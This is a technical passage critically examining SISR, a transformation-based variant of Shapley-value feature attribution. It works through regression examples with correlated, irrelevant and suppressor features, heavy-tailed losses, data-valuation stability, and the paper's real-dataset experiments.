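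For the two R² features, this calculation gives starting contributions of about 0.72 and 0.69, or 51% and 49%. Their sums are already in the right order, so the isotonic step changes nothing and the program stops, even though the payoff is exactly additive with shares of 75% and 25%. Multiplying the original payoffs by 3.16 instead of 10,000 would give 75% and 25%, because the targets would then match contributions of length 1. Squaring the payoffs and using the published multiplier gives 51% and 49% again. Getting the same shares on two payoff scales therefore does not show that they are correct.

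Three features with weights of 1, 2 and 4 have coalition payoffs from 1 to 7. The first pass of the same procedure gives them contributions in the ratio 79:81:85. Features 1 and 2 together outweigh feature 3, which contradicts the order of the payoffs, so the program moves credit to feature 3 until the contradiction disappears. The shares approach about 25%, 25% and 50%, which is one corner of the triangle of possible answers. Payoffs built from weights of 1, 3 and 9 lead to almost the same result, although their true shares are 8%, 23% and 69%.

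This may explain why the simulation worked so well. For ten features, the matching corner has weights of (2, 2, 4, 8, …, 512), while the simulation used (1, 2, 4, 8, …, 512). The two sets differ only in the weight of the smallest feature, which hardly affects the curve. If the program starts from nearly equal contributions and moves to that corner, it will closely match true contributions that are powers of two, whether or not the payoffs contain evidence for them. Powers of three would be a better test, since they put the coalitions in the same order but imply a different curve.

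### How ties change the taxi answer

For the taxi fare, the result depends on a rule that users might easily overlook. Under the rule in slides for a talk by She, coalitions with equal payoffs must have equal transformed values. Then γ₁ must be 0 because {2} and {1, 2} both cost 7, and γ₂ must be 0 because {3} and {2, 3} both cost 10. The weights are therefore proportional to (0, 0, 1), so passenger 3 gets all the credit. The transformation is flat from 0 to 7, so no strictly increasing T fits exactly. This answer could still be useful for feature selection, where feature 3 alone is enough.

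The rule in She's paper lets tied coalitions have different transformed values. The remaining conditions are:

0 ≤ γ₁ ≤ γ₂ and γ₁ + γ₂ ≤ γ₃

These are the conditions for the triangle in the previous example, so (1, 2, 4) now fits as well as (0, 0, 1) does. The Shapley values, (1, 3, 6), and the stand-alone fares, (3, 7, 10), also fit without error. Passenger 3's share can be anything from 50% to 100%. With the Shapley values as weights, the four coalitions that cost 10 have transformed values of 6, 7, 9 and 10, so T is no longer a function of the payoff.

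The same rule explains part of the result for She's winner-takes-all simulation with 20 features. Even when ties are left unconstrained, each contribution must be at least as large as all the smaller ones combined. The order therefore requires the curve to be steep but does not determine exactly how steep.

The appropriate rule depends on why the payoffs are equal. The taxi's ties result from how the fare works, so T should preserve them. If two R² values are equal only because the analyst rounded them to two decimals, it makes sense to let their transformed values differ. An analyst who is unsure can fit both versions and report whether the shares change.

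### Checking a fitted scale

Before fitting T, it is useful to count violations of de Finetti's condition. The analyst removes the shared features from every pair of coalitions and groups the pairs that leave the same two coalitions. Within each group, the payoff comparison should always have the same result. Ten features give 523,776 pairs in 29,524 groups. The secret holder has 28 pairs in 13 groups, and five of the groups are inconsistent. The order reverses in two of these, and the other three contain both ties and differences.

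Sampling error can also reverse the order of two nearly equal payoffs, so the size of the violations matters as well as their number. Resampling the data, as Carlson and colleagues do in their rank test for mutations, can show which reversals are too large to be noise. Large reversals are a reason to report interactions instead of relying on a transformation.

With five or more features, a count of zero still does not prove that an additive scale exists. Linear programming, which can solve sets of linear inequalities, can settle the question for exact payoffs. The analyst lists the coalitions in order of payoff and looks for feature weights whose total rises by at least 1 whenever the payoff rises and stays the same when payoffs tie. Any positive number could replace 1, because multiplying all the weights by a positive constant does not change the order. Ten features require ten unknown weights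 and 1,023 comparisons between neighbours in the list.

An analyst who then uses SISR should run it from several starting lists, including different multiples of the payoffs, and compare both the shares and the losses. If the losses are equal but the shares differ, the data cannot identify which shares are right. Agreement between runs is encouraging but not conclusive, because different starting lists can lead to the same small part of a wide range of possible answers.

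When payoffs have an exact additive scale and positive contributions, the analyst can calculate the full range of possible shares for each feature. With the weights fixed to sum to 1, two linear programs per feature find its smallest and largest share. When payoffs are noisy, there may be no weights that satisfy every comparison, so the analyst has to search for the range among solutions whose loss is close to the minimum. This is harder because the problem is non-convex. Trying more starting points can reveal a wider range but cannot guarantee that its limits have been found.

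A chart for the two R² features could then show that feature 1's share lies between 50% and 100%, instead of a single bar at 51%. Anyone who needs one number has to add an assumption about T, such as a preference for the simplest curve that fits. The simplest curve here is a straight line, which reproduces the Shapley split of 75% to 25%.

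## What dependent and irrelevant features do to the payoff

When the features in a linear regression are uncorrelated, R² is additive and needs no transformation. But real features are usually correlated, and many have no effect on the outcome. She claims to be the first to show that either condition alone can make R² so far from additive that a monotone transformation is "indispensable". For small regressions, we can calculate both effects exactly and see what such a transformation can correct.

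### Overlapping features

Suppose two features have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the outcome and correlation ρ with each other. Their stand-alone payoffs are r₁² and r₂², and together they reach

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2ρr₁r₂) / (1 − ρ²)

If both features have the same correlation r with the outcome, this simplifies to 2r²/(1 + ρ). The payoff is therefore 2r², the sum of their separate payoffs, when the features are uncorrelated, and little more than r² when they are near-copies. If ρ is negative, the pair's payoff is greater than the sum.

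The formula extends to k features that all have correlation r with the outcome and ρ with one another:

R² = kr² / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With r = 0.3, the payoffs are:

| Number of features | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.120 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.450 | 0.150 | 0.098 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.164 | 0.099 |

When ρ is positive, R² levels off at r²/ρ. Solving the R² formula for k gives the transformation T(u) = (1 − ρ)u / (r² − ρu), which removes this curvature completely by converting each payoff u into the number of features that produced it. For ρ = 0.9, T is extremely steep near u = 0.1. But the attributions were already correct without the transformation, because the features are interchangeable and each gets an equal share on every scale.

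### A payoff that a transformation repairs

Features of unequal quality are a better test. Suppose each feature is a reading of the outcome from a different instrument, with its own independent error. Let the strength sⱼ of a reading be the variance of the outcome divided by the variance of the error. The best linear prediction from a coalition leaves a fraction 1/(1 + Σsⱼ) of the outcome's variance unexplained, so

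R² = Σsⱼ / (1 + Σsⱼ) and R² / (1 − R²) = Σsⱼ

The transformation R²/(1 − R²) therefore makes the payoff exactly additive, although the readings are correlated with one another. It is the simplest of She's odds forms. With strengths of 1 and 2, the results are:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| R² / (1 − R²) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Share of R² (Shapley) | 39% | 61% | 100% |
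| Share after the transformation | 33% | 67% | 100% |

A practical advantage of the transformed shares is that they stay the same whether the analyst averages two readings or enters them separately. Suppose the reading of strength 2 is the average of two readings of strength 1. If the analyst enters those two separately, their ordinary Shapley shares add up to 67%, but the average gets only 61%. The transformed share is 67% either way. The gap grows as the instruments improve. With strengths of 100 and 200, either reading alone explains at least 99% of the variance, so the ordinary shares are almost equal.

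This repair requires knowing how the data were generated. The order of the payoffs alone is consistent with any share from 50% to 100% for the better feature, as with the earlier pair of R² values. SISR's published starting values would again give that feature about 51%, which is further from the right answer than its ordinary Shapley share.

### A payoff that no transformation repairs

A suppressor variable is the regression counterpart of feature 1 in the secret-holder game, which was useless alone but necessary for the best result. For example, a written test of mechanical skill may also reward fast reading. Reading speed may be unrelated to how well someone repairs engines, but a regression can use it to subtract the advantage fast readers have on the test.

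Suppose the test score has a correlation of 0.6 with job performance, and reading speed is uncorrelated with performance but has a correlation of 0.5 with the test score. The test alone has an R² of 0.36, reading speed alone has an R² of 0, and the two together have an R² of 0.36/(1 − 0.25) = 0.48. As in the secret-holder game, no strictly increasing T can make this payoff additive.

In a real sample, reading speed would have an R² slightly above 0, and a very steep T could then fit these payoffs. Adding a third feature can rule out any such T. Suppose age is uncorrelated with the other two features and has an R² of 0.04. Alone, age has a higher R² than reading speed (0.04 versus 0), but when each is combined with the test score, reading speed gives the higher R² (0.48 versus 0.40). Because the order reverses, no increasing T can make these payoffs additive, and small sampling errors would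 not change that.

The ranking also depends on the scale. On R², reading speed has a Shapley value of 0.06 and age has 0.04. If the analyst uses R instead, the values become 0.045 for reading speed and 0.115 for age, so age ranks higher. Both R and R² are common measures of regression fit.

### She's R² simulations

She looked for these effects by fitting SISR to R² payoffs from simulated regressions. In the first design, every feature had a coefficient of 3 and the noise had variance 1. The correlation between neighbouring features was 0.5, and it halved with each further place between them. There were 8 or 15 features, and five times as many observations as features.

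The estimated T curved upwards very steeply. Its logarithm was still curved, and taking the logarithm again made it nearly straight. Logistic regressions with the same features, scored by a likelihood-based pseudo-R², also gave strongly curved transformations. The curvature in these regressions could have a cause other than correlation, because a pseudo-R² need not be additive even when the features are independent.

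The strong curvature in the linear case is unsurprising. With 15 features, the model explains 99.7% of the outcome's variance in the population. Each feature alone explains between 10% and 22%, and these stand-alone payoffs add up to about 2.8, nearly three times the payoff of the full model. Most payoffs are therefore close to 1, and T has to stretch that end of the scale. The ordinary Shapley shares could still be quite reasonable, because the features are almost interchangeable, apart from those near the ends of the row, which have fewer close neighbours. The simulation results include only T, not a comparison of the attributions.

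The second design always had 15 features. It varied the correlation between neighbouring features (0, 0.5 or 0.9) and the number of relevant features (2, 8 or 15), which had a coefficient of 3 while the rest had 0. SISR ran without a limit on the number of features. Higher correlation made T more curved, even when all the features were relevant. With few relevant features, T broke into segments with very different slopes. This happened even with two relevant features and no correlation, so She concludes that irrelevant features alone can distort the payoff.

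### Irrelevant features that are independent of the rest

That conclusion is false in the population. With independent features, each relevant feature adds 9/19, or 0.474, to R² whatever else is in the model, and each irrelevant feature adds nothing. The payoff is therefore exactly additive, and the ordinary Shapley value of every irrelevant feature is 0.

What breaks additivity is the finite sample. A feature that has nothing to do with the outcome still has some chance correlation with it, so adding the feature to a regression raises R² a little. On average it removes the same fraction of whatever variance remains unexplained, so it adds more to a poor model than to a good one. If the second design also had five observations per feature, or 75 in all, the 13 irrelevant features together would be expected to have these effects:

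| Relevant features in the model | R² in the population | Expected rise from the irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.18 |
| One | 0.474 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.947 | 0.01 |

The coalitions therefore fall into three bands with wide gaps between them. On an additive scale, the irrelevant features must add the same amount in each band, so T must be about 18 times as steep in the top band as in the bottom one. If SISR gives these features no weight, T is flat within each band and jumps between bands. In both cases, T breaks into segments, as in the simulation.

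More data would narrow the bands, but SISR would still be vulnerable because it uses only the order of the payoffs. Even with population payoffs, where all the coalitions in a band tie exactly, this order isn't enough to show that the irrelevant features are worthless. Suppose each relevant feature gets a weight of 13 and each irrelevant one gets 1. A coalition's total weight is then between 0 and 13 in the bottom band, 13 and 26 in the middle band, and 26 and 39 in the top band. These totals never contradict the order of the payoffs, so the error is 0 under the rule for ties in She's paper, even though the irrelevant features together receive a third of the credit.

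A limit of two features would rule out this solution, which is a good argument for SISR's sparsity constraint. Ordinary Shapley values do fairly well here without such a constraint. In the sample of 75, they would give the 13 irrelevant features a total of about 0.09 out of 0.96.

A more direct remedy is to correct the payoff with adjusted R², which subtracts the improvement expected by chance alone, given the number of features and observations. Another option is to measure each model's R² on data it was not fitted to. Neither correction is a monotone transformation of the original payoff, since two coalitions of different sizes may have the same R² and need different corrections.

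### Irrelevant features that are correlated with relevant ones

Correlation creates a problem that more data cannot solve. In the second design with a correlation of 0.5 and two relevant features, features 1 and 3 have a coefficient of 3 and feature 2 lies between them with a coefficient of 0. The population payoffs for these three features are:

| Coalition | R² |
|---|---|
| {2} | 0.383 |
| {1} or {3} | 0.598 |
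| {1, 2} or {2, 3} | 0.670 |
| {1, 3} | 0.957 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.957 |

Feature 2 predicts the outcome quite well on its own because it carries information about the other two, but it adds nothing once both of them are present. On an additive scale, γ₂ would have to be positive for the first row and 0 for the last, so no strictly increasing T can make the payoff additive. This usually happens when a feature matters only as a stand-in for others, and She presents it as a reason to transform the payoff.

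In a sample, adding feature 2 to the other two would raise R² from perhaps 0.957 to 0.958. Weights of 2, 1 and 2 then reproduce the order of the coalitions, but T must rise as much between 0.957 and 0.958 as it does between 0 and 0.383. SISR can therefore return a perfect fit with a curve so steep near the top that a sampling error takes up a fifth of the transformed scale.

The ordinary Shapley values give feature 2 about 16% of the credit. Whether that is too much depends on whether the analyst wants to know which features the regression uses or which carry information about the outcome. Several methods address this distinction by changing the payoff or the features instead of the scale.

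### Estimating the payoff with the dependence included

For a single prediction, the same disagreement appears as the choice between interventional and conditional removal. Take the model f(x) = x₁, and let both features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. For someone with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the results are:

| Removal | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
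| Interventional | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75, 0.25 |

No increasing function turns the first row into the second, because {2} and the empty coalition have equal payoffs in only one of the rows. A learned T therefore cannot correct a payoff estimated with the wrong kind of removal.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, replaced KernelSHAP's interventional sampling with estimates of the conditional distribution. One version assumes that the features are jointly normal. Another gives more weight to training examples whose known features are similar to those of the person whose prediction is being explained. A third combines the two, using similar examples when at most three features are known and the normal distribution otherwise, because similar examples become rare as more features have to match.

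Aas and colleagues tested these versions on simulated data for which they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values. In a linear model with three normal features, all of them beat the original KernelSHAP when the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a harder test with ten skewed, dependent features and a tree model, the combined version had an average error of 0.199, compared with 1.182 for the original KernelSHAP and 1.181 for TreeSHAP, which its developers expected to handle some of the dependence.

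These are large improvements for an analyst who wants the conditional payoff, but they do not make it more additive and may make it less so. In the table above, the interventional payoff is already additive, while the conditional payoff has no additive scale, for the same reason as in the three-feature regression.

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, argue that users may need to know both whether a model uses a feature and whether that feature matters through its association with one the model uses. They imagine a model that predicts reoffending only from a person's criminal record, in a population where record and race are correlated. A defendant who asks whether the model uses race should see an attribution of 0 for race. If a model with the same formula predicts heart attacks only from heart rate,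 a patient may want to know that obesity matters through its association with heart rate.

Michiels and colleagues split each marginal contribution into two parts. The first is the change in the expected prediction when the feature takes its actual value but expectations for the still-unknown features stay the same. The second is the further change when the analyst updates those expectations too. In the numerical example, all of feature 1's 0.75 belongs to the first part and all of feature 2's 0.25 to the second, which shows that feature 2 matters only through its correlation with feature 1. The split needs no causal diagram, but for the same reason it cannot show whether losing weight would help the patient. They agree that causal effects would be more intuitive, but use associations because causal knowledge is often unavailable.

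### Correlation distortion

In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) doubt that averaging over coalitions is a good response to correlation. They compare the Shapley value with LOCO ("leave out covariates"), the increase in squared prediction error from dropping one feature from the full model and refitting. In a linear model, LOCO equals the feature's squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other features cannot predict. A feature with a large coefficient can therefore have a LOCO near 0 if the others predict it well, an effect the paper calls correlation distortion.

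They also define a decorrelated LOCO, the value that LOCO would have if the feature kept its own distribution but were independent of the others. In a linear model, after division by the feature's variance, it equals the squared coefficient. The table applies their four test cases to feature 1 among ten features with variance 1:

| Outcome, apart from noise | Features | LOCO | Shapley value | Decorrelated LOCO |
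|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Independent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁ | Identical | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| X₂ + … + X₁₀ | Independent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₂ + … + X₁₀ | Identical | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |

(The paper's formula for the last Shapley value leaves out the division among the features. The figure of 8.1 is a tenth of the explained variance, which is 81.)

Verdinelli and Wasserman object that the Shapley value for feature 1 is very small in the second row, where the feature produces the outcome, and large in the last row, where the feature has no effect. A monotone transformation would not help, because identical features contribute equally to every coalition and so get equal shares on any scale.

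The objection is less persuasive when the features really are identical. The outcomes 9X₁ and X₂ + … + X₁₀ would then produce the same data, yet the decorrelated LOCO of feature 1 would be 81 for the first and 0 for the second, and no analyst could find out which is right. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept this. They prefer a measure that cannot be estimated here to one that makes every feature look unimportant, but they call the choice a matter of opinion.

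Their measure, decorrelated LOCO, also has a drawback when the correlation is strong but imperfect. Like interventional removal, it needs predictions for feature combinations that rarely or never occur. In a simulation where another feature was roughly three times the square of the relevant one, the estimate was much too small. They describe correcting for correlation as a "Faustian bargain" and recommend a compromise that divides ordinary LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. This also gives the squared coefficient in a linear model, but uses only combinations that occur in the data. In nonlinear models, correlation still distorts it somewhat.

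They also briefly explore Shapley weights that favour coalitions that predict the outcome well and have little correlation with the feature in question. In two test models, the result was closer to decorrelated LOCO than ordinary LOCO was. Reweighting changes which coalitions count, which a transformation of the payoffs cannot do.

### Making the features independent first

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) transforms the features instead of transforming the payoff as SISR does. Its method, DFI, maps the original features X to mutually independent features Z, measures the importance of each Z, and passes that importance back to the original features according to how strongly each one varies with each Z.

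For a linear model with jointly normal, standardised features, the calculation is short. Let Σ be the correlation matrix and A its symmetric square root, so that A × A = Σ. The independent features are Z = A⁻¹X, and

importance of Zⱼ = ( Σₗ Aⱼₗ βₗ )²

importance of Xₗ = Σⱼ Aⱼₗ² × importance of Zⱼ

where βₗ is the coefficient of Xₗ and each sum runs over the features in its subscript. The squares in each column of A add up to 1, so nothing is lost on the way back, and the results add up to the explained variance. This reproduces a decomposition of R² that the statistician Abraham Genizi published in 1993, and DFI extends it to nonlinear models.

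With two features, DFI gives the same values as the ordinary Shapley attribution of R², because both methods divide the whole R² and both give the two features values that differ by r₁² − r₂². DFI therefore gives the suppressor 0.06 and divides the credit for the two instrument readings 39% to 61%, not 33% to 67%. An analyst who removes the correlation between the features thus gets the attributions that SISR is meant to correct. With more features the methods can differ, though perhaps only slightly. In the three-feature regression, the feature with a coefficient of 0 gets 14% from DFI and 16% from the Shapley value.

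Du and colleagues compared several methods on simulated data with 2,000 observations, using random forests to estimate the regressions. In one test, the outcome was 5X₁ plus noise, and X₂ had a correlation of 0.8 with X₁. The explained variance is 25, but in theory LOCO assigns only 9 to X₁. DFI and the Shapley value should both assign 17 to X₁ and 8 to X₂. In the simulation, both gave X₁ at least 16 and X₂ a smaller, positive value.

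In a second test, the outcome depended on the cosines of two correlated features. Only DFI's values added up to roughly the explained variance. Exact Shapley values would have done so too, so the sampled ones fell short because of estimation error. DFI has an advantage in estimation because it needs no separate regression for each coalition, and it ran much faster than the sampled Shapley values. It also provides confidence intervals, which SISR lacks.

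The method's main real-data example is a study of HIV's resistance to the antibody VRC01, with 611 virus samples and 832 features in 14 groups. The three highest-scoring groups described the sites where the antibody binds, other sites that vary with them, and sugar molecules that affect binding. An earlier analysis with a different importance measure also singled out the binding sites and the sugars. That agreement suggests the biological signal is real, but it does not show how best to divide credit among the correlated groups.

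DFI also involves arbitrary choices. Du and colleagues consider two identical features and represent them by one new feature that carries all the information and another that is pure noise. Each copy then receives the full explained variance, so the total is counted twice. The symmetric formula above would give each copy half. Du and colleagues respond that the representation is part of the question, like the choice of a loss function, and that analysts should report it.

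Interactions also inflate the total. If the outcome is the product of two independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the explained variance is 1, but DFI gives each feature a value of 1, for a total of 2. The Shapley value would give each 0.5, so it is the one to use for dividing up explained variance. Neither measure is suited to deciding which features to drop, because two copies of the same feature can both score highly even though the model needs only one of them. Du and colleagues recommend measures like LOCO for that purpose.

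## Heavy tails, loss scales and the evidence from real datasets

She also attributes non-additive payoffs to heavy tails and the choice of loss scale. "Heavy tails" can mean that a few coalitions have payoffs far above or below the rest, which an increasing transformation can bring closer to the others. It can also mean that a few cases in the data produce most of the loss behind each payoff. This may put the coalitions in the wrong order, which an increasing transformation can't correct because it preserves order.

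### How a few cases can reorder coalitions

A performance payoff is an average over cases, such as a model's mean squared error on 100 houses. Averages are unreliable when rare cases have enormous errors. A standard example is the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which resembles a normal distribution in the middle but produces many more extreme values. Errors from it have a variance of 3, so their population mean square is finite, but the squared errors have infinite variance. Halving the typical sampling error of their average takes about eight times as many cases, instead of the usual four.

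Part of the problem cancels out, because a payoff compares two losses on the same cases. If two coalitions predict a and b for a case with outcome y, their squared errors differ by

(y − a)² − (y − b)² = (b − a)(2y − a − b)

The y² terms cancel, so an extreme outcome affects the difference in proportion to its size rather than its square. If the outcome's noise has heavy tails but the predictions don't, the difference has a finite variance, though it can still be large when y is far from both predictions.

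A heavy-tailed feature causes a bigger problem. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂, and the model computes this sum, replacing any missing feature with 0. In 100 cases, x₁ is always 2 or −2, while x₂ is 1 or −1 in 99 cases and 20 in the other. When the model is given only one feature, its error e is the value of the missing one.

| Measure of loss | Only feature 1 known | Only feature 2 known | Higher-ranked feature |
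|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of e² | 4.99 | 4.00 | 2 |
| 1 − exp(−0.1 × mean of e²) | 0.39 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Mean of 1 − exp(−0.1 × e²) | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Mean of the absolute error | 1.19 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Median of ten group means of e² | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1 |

Under mean squared error, one extreme case in 100 puts feature 2 ahead. The next two rows use the same exponential curve, which levels off for large errors. Applying the curve after averaging keeps the order of the coalitions, as SISR's T would. Applying it to each case before averaging limits the extreme case's influence, and feature 1 moves ahead.

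The last row keeps the squared error but replaces the ordinary average with a robust one. The analyst splits the cases into ten groups of ten, averages within each group and takes the median of the ten averages. The result still estimates the mean squared error, but tends to be too low when squared errors are skewed. A robust loss, such as the absolute error, changes the quantity being estimated. Neither the robust average nor the robust loss is an improvement for an insurer that wants to know which features help predict its few ruinous claims.

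The SISR experiments don't isolate this mechanism, because none of the simulations has heavy-tailed noise. A direct test would simulate the same regression with normal errors and with heavy-tailed errors of equal variance, then compare each method's rankings with those from the population payoffs.

### Rankings from noisy payoffs

The best evidence on noisy payoffs comes from methods like Data Shapley, which value training examples instead of features. A neural network trained twice on the same examples can differ in accuracy because training is partly random. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) valued 20 images, five of them with wrong labels, in five runs that differed only in this randomness. It measured how well the rankings from these runs agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average agreement was 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf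 values, which weight all coalitions equally. It was 0.001 for leave-one-out values, which measure the loss of accuracy when one example is removed from the full set.

To explain the difference, Wang and Jia define a safety margin. Suppose player i beats player j by at least τ on average at every coalition size. The margin is the smallest error that could reverse their order, where the size of an error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in all the payoffs. Their formulas give these margins, in multiples of τ:

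| Players | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 20 | 1 | 13 | 512 |

The Shapley value gives each very small or very large coalition a large weight, so errors in those few payoffs can distort it a lot. With ten features, the Banzhaf value's advantage is modest. If the payoffs have independent errors of equal size, and feature i adds more than feature j by the same amount to every coalition that contains neither, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gap between i and j is 2.7 times as high for Banzhaf values as for Shapley values.

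Heavy-tailed losses produce a different kind of error, because one extreme case affects many coalitions in the same direction. In the example with 100 cases, the Banzhaf values equal the Shapley values and also put feature 2 first. Heavy tails also weaken guarantees that depend on bounded noise, because heavy-tailed noise has no small bound. For example, Tian and colleagues consider a payoff that is a sum of contributions plus noise no larger than ξ. The Shapley values of any m players then add up to within (2m + 1)ξ of their coalition's payoff.

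A stable ranking may also be less accurate. Wang and Jia used several methods to find mislabelled examples in 13 datasets. The Banzhaf value did best on six, and the ordinary Shapley value did better than it on four.

Later work changed the performance measure instead of the noise. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) ranked training examples by Shapley values computed from accuracy and from F1, a score that balances missed positives against false alarms. On a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order), agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset to −0.47 on a credit dataset. Banzhaf rankings agreed with each other better than Shapley rankings did on seven of the eight datasets. Accuracy and F1 can order the same models differently, so no increasing T could convert one into the other.

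*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) includes mean squared error and its square root among its measures. The two always rank models in the same order, but switching between them moved many training examples a long way in the Shapley ranking. This supports She's claim that ordinary Shapley values are sensitive to scale. Diehl and Wilson conclude that someone who wants to favour particular data contributors could do so by choosing among defensible measures.

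### The prostate data

The first real dataset in the SISR paper describes men with prostate cancer. The paper uses eight features to predict the logarithm of tumour volume, with the R² of refitted regressions as the payoff. Capsular penetration (how far the cancer has grown into the prostate's outer layer) and PSA (a protein in the blood) are the two most important features under both ordinary Shapley values and SISR.

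They disagree about seminal vesicle invasion, which records whether the cancer has reached the glands behind the prostate. Its ordinary Shapley value ranks third, with more than 10% of the total, while SISR gives it almost nothing. She treats SISR's answer as correct, partly because the feature has a p-value of 0.6 in the full regression. Stepwise selection, which adds or removes one feature at a time, discards it under both of the usual criteria, and the lasso, which shrinks coefficients towards 0, selects it last. She also cites medical studies as showing that it is not a "primary driver".

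The p-value depends on a single comparison, between the regression with all eight features and the one without seminal vesicle invasion. The Shapley value averages 128 such comparisons, one for each coalition of the other seven features. The correlations in the public dataset, which covers 97 men, show how much the results can differ:

| Features already in the regression | Rise in R² from seminal vesicle invasion | Rise in R² from age |
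|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Capsular penetration and PSA | less than 0.001 | 0.008 |

Seminal vesicle invasion therefore ranks third as a predictor of tumour volume, both by stand-alone R² and by Shapley value, but it is almost redundant once the two best predictors are in the model.

SISR's answer is hard to reconcile with its own model. In an exactly T-additive payoff, a feature's contribution on the original scale equals its stand-alone payoff, here 0.29. If its transformed contribution is almost 0, T must be nearly flat from 0 to 0.29. The five features with lower stand-alone payoffs would then also have to get almost nothing, whatever they add to larger regressions. The table also shows age moving ahead of seminal vesicle invasion when the two best features are present, which no increasing T allows. Sampling error could explain the gap in that row, but the fall from 0.29 to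 almost nothing is too large to explain that way.

The p-value and stepwise selection are reasonable standards for deciding whether a regression needs the feature, but poor ones for deciding whether a Shapley value is right. Stepwise selection, for example, would discard one of two identical features, although both carry the same information. Conversely, Sarpong and Commey warn that Shapley's axioms do not make a score suitable for feature selection, because the payoff also has to match the goal of the selection.

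A significance test can come closer to what the Shapley value measures. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a selected feature reduces the loss in any coalition of the other selected features. Its p-values also account for using the same data to select the features. A feature like seminal vesicle invasion could have a high p-value in the full regression and a very low one in this test. The method assumes Gaussian noise with a known variance, so heavy tails could make its results unreliable.

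The medical argument is weaker still. Judging by their titles, the two studies that She cites concern whether seminal vesicle invasion predicts a patient's prognosis, whereas her payoff measures how well it predicts the tumour's current size. Invasion may well result from a large tumour, in which case it could predict tumour size well without causing it. The choice of outcome also matters. When Robert Tibshirani introduced the lasso in 1996, he used these data to predict PSA, and invasion was one of only three features that the lasso kept.

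### Housing, credit and diabetes on two scales

For the other three datasets, attributions were calculated with two payoffs each, based on mean squared error (MSE) or cross-entropy (CE). In every case the ordinary Shapley values changed.

| Dataset | First payoff | Second payoff | Change in the ordinary Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | −MSE | exp(−c × MSE) | Distance to employment centres goes from minor to leading; bordering the Charles River turns negative |
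| South German credit | −CE | −exp(c × CE) | The negative value for length of residence grows almost fourfold |
| Pima diabetes | −CE | An exponential of −CE | Many features come close to blood glucose; number of pregnancies turns negative |

The models were ensembles of decision trees. The credit data have 20 features and therefore 1,048,576 coalitions, of which She evaluated 1,000.

SISR's attributions changed much less. For housing, its T was nearly straight with the first payoff and strongly curved with the second, but the attributions showed almost the same pattern with both. For credit, length of residence received an attribution close to 0 with both payoffs. The diabetes attributions were nearly identical when SISR kept all eight features, and limiting it to six or four left the ranking largely unchanged.

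The exponentials shrink payoffs severely. For housing, c is 50 divided by the largest MSE of any coalition. The worst coalition then has a payoff of e⁻⁵⁰, which is practically 0, and a coalition with a tenth of that error has a payoff of only 0.007. To see how this affects the shares, suppose the MSE is 100 with no features, and three features lower it by 60, 29 and 1, regardless of which others are present.

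| Reduction in MSE | Share with −MSE | Share with exp(−0.5 × MSE) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 67% | 43% |
| 29 | 32% | 43% |
| 1 | 1% | 13% |

Most of the second payoff depends on having both strong features, so they share it almost equally. The weak feature gains as well, because lowering the MSE from 11 to 10 raises the payoff by about 65%. This probably explains much of the diabetes result, where many features had attributions close to that of glucose. It doesn't explain the changes in rank and sign, since distorting an exactly additive payoff preserves both.

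The credit exponential has the opposite emphasis. It is steepest where the loss is highest, so it gives more weight to what features add to poor coalitions. She presents it as the preference of a risk-averse person, who may have good reason to want different attributions. The negative value grows fourfold, but that is hard to interpret on its own because the exponential also changes the units. Comparing shares of the total would be fairer.

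She calls the housing exponential a robust payoff that reduces the penalty for large, unpredictable errors. But it acts on the average error over all the houses, so a few extreme houses can still determine the order of the coalitions, as in the second row of the table with 100 cases. To reduce their influence, the exponential would have to act on each house's error before averaging.

### Invariance and correctness

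She concludes that SISR gives stable attributions across "radically different payoff constructions". But within each of the three pairs, the second payoff is an increasing function of the first, so both put the coalitions in the same order. SISR's best solutions depend only on that order, so they should agree within each pair whether or not they are right. The experiments do check whether the program's starting values, which depend on the scale, lead it to different answers. The prostate data have only one payoff, so they don't test stability.

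Many other rules would pass the same test. Ranking features by their stand-alone payoffs gives the same order on every increasing scale, and so does lex-cel, which compares how often features appear in the best coalitions. In the secret-holder game, lex-cel ranks feature 1 first, while the stand-alone payoffs rank it last. The two rankings are equally stable, so stability is no reason to prefer either one.

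Leave-one-out values are an even clearer example. Diehl and Wilson point out that no increasing transformation can change the leave-one-out ranking, because that ranking depends only on the order of the payoffs with one player missing. In Wang and Jia's experiment, leave-one-out rankings were essentially unrelated from one run to the next.

Invariance is still an advantage when the scale is arbitrary. But a stronger test of SISR would use payoffs that can rank the coalitions differently, such as squared and absolute error, or the same loss on two halves of the test data.

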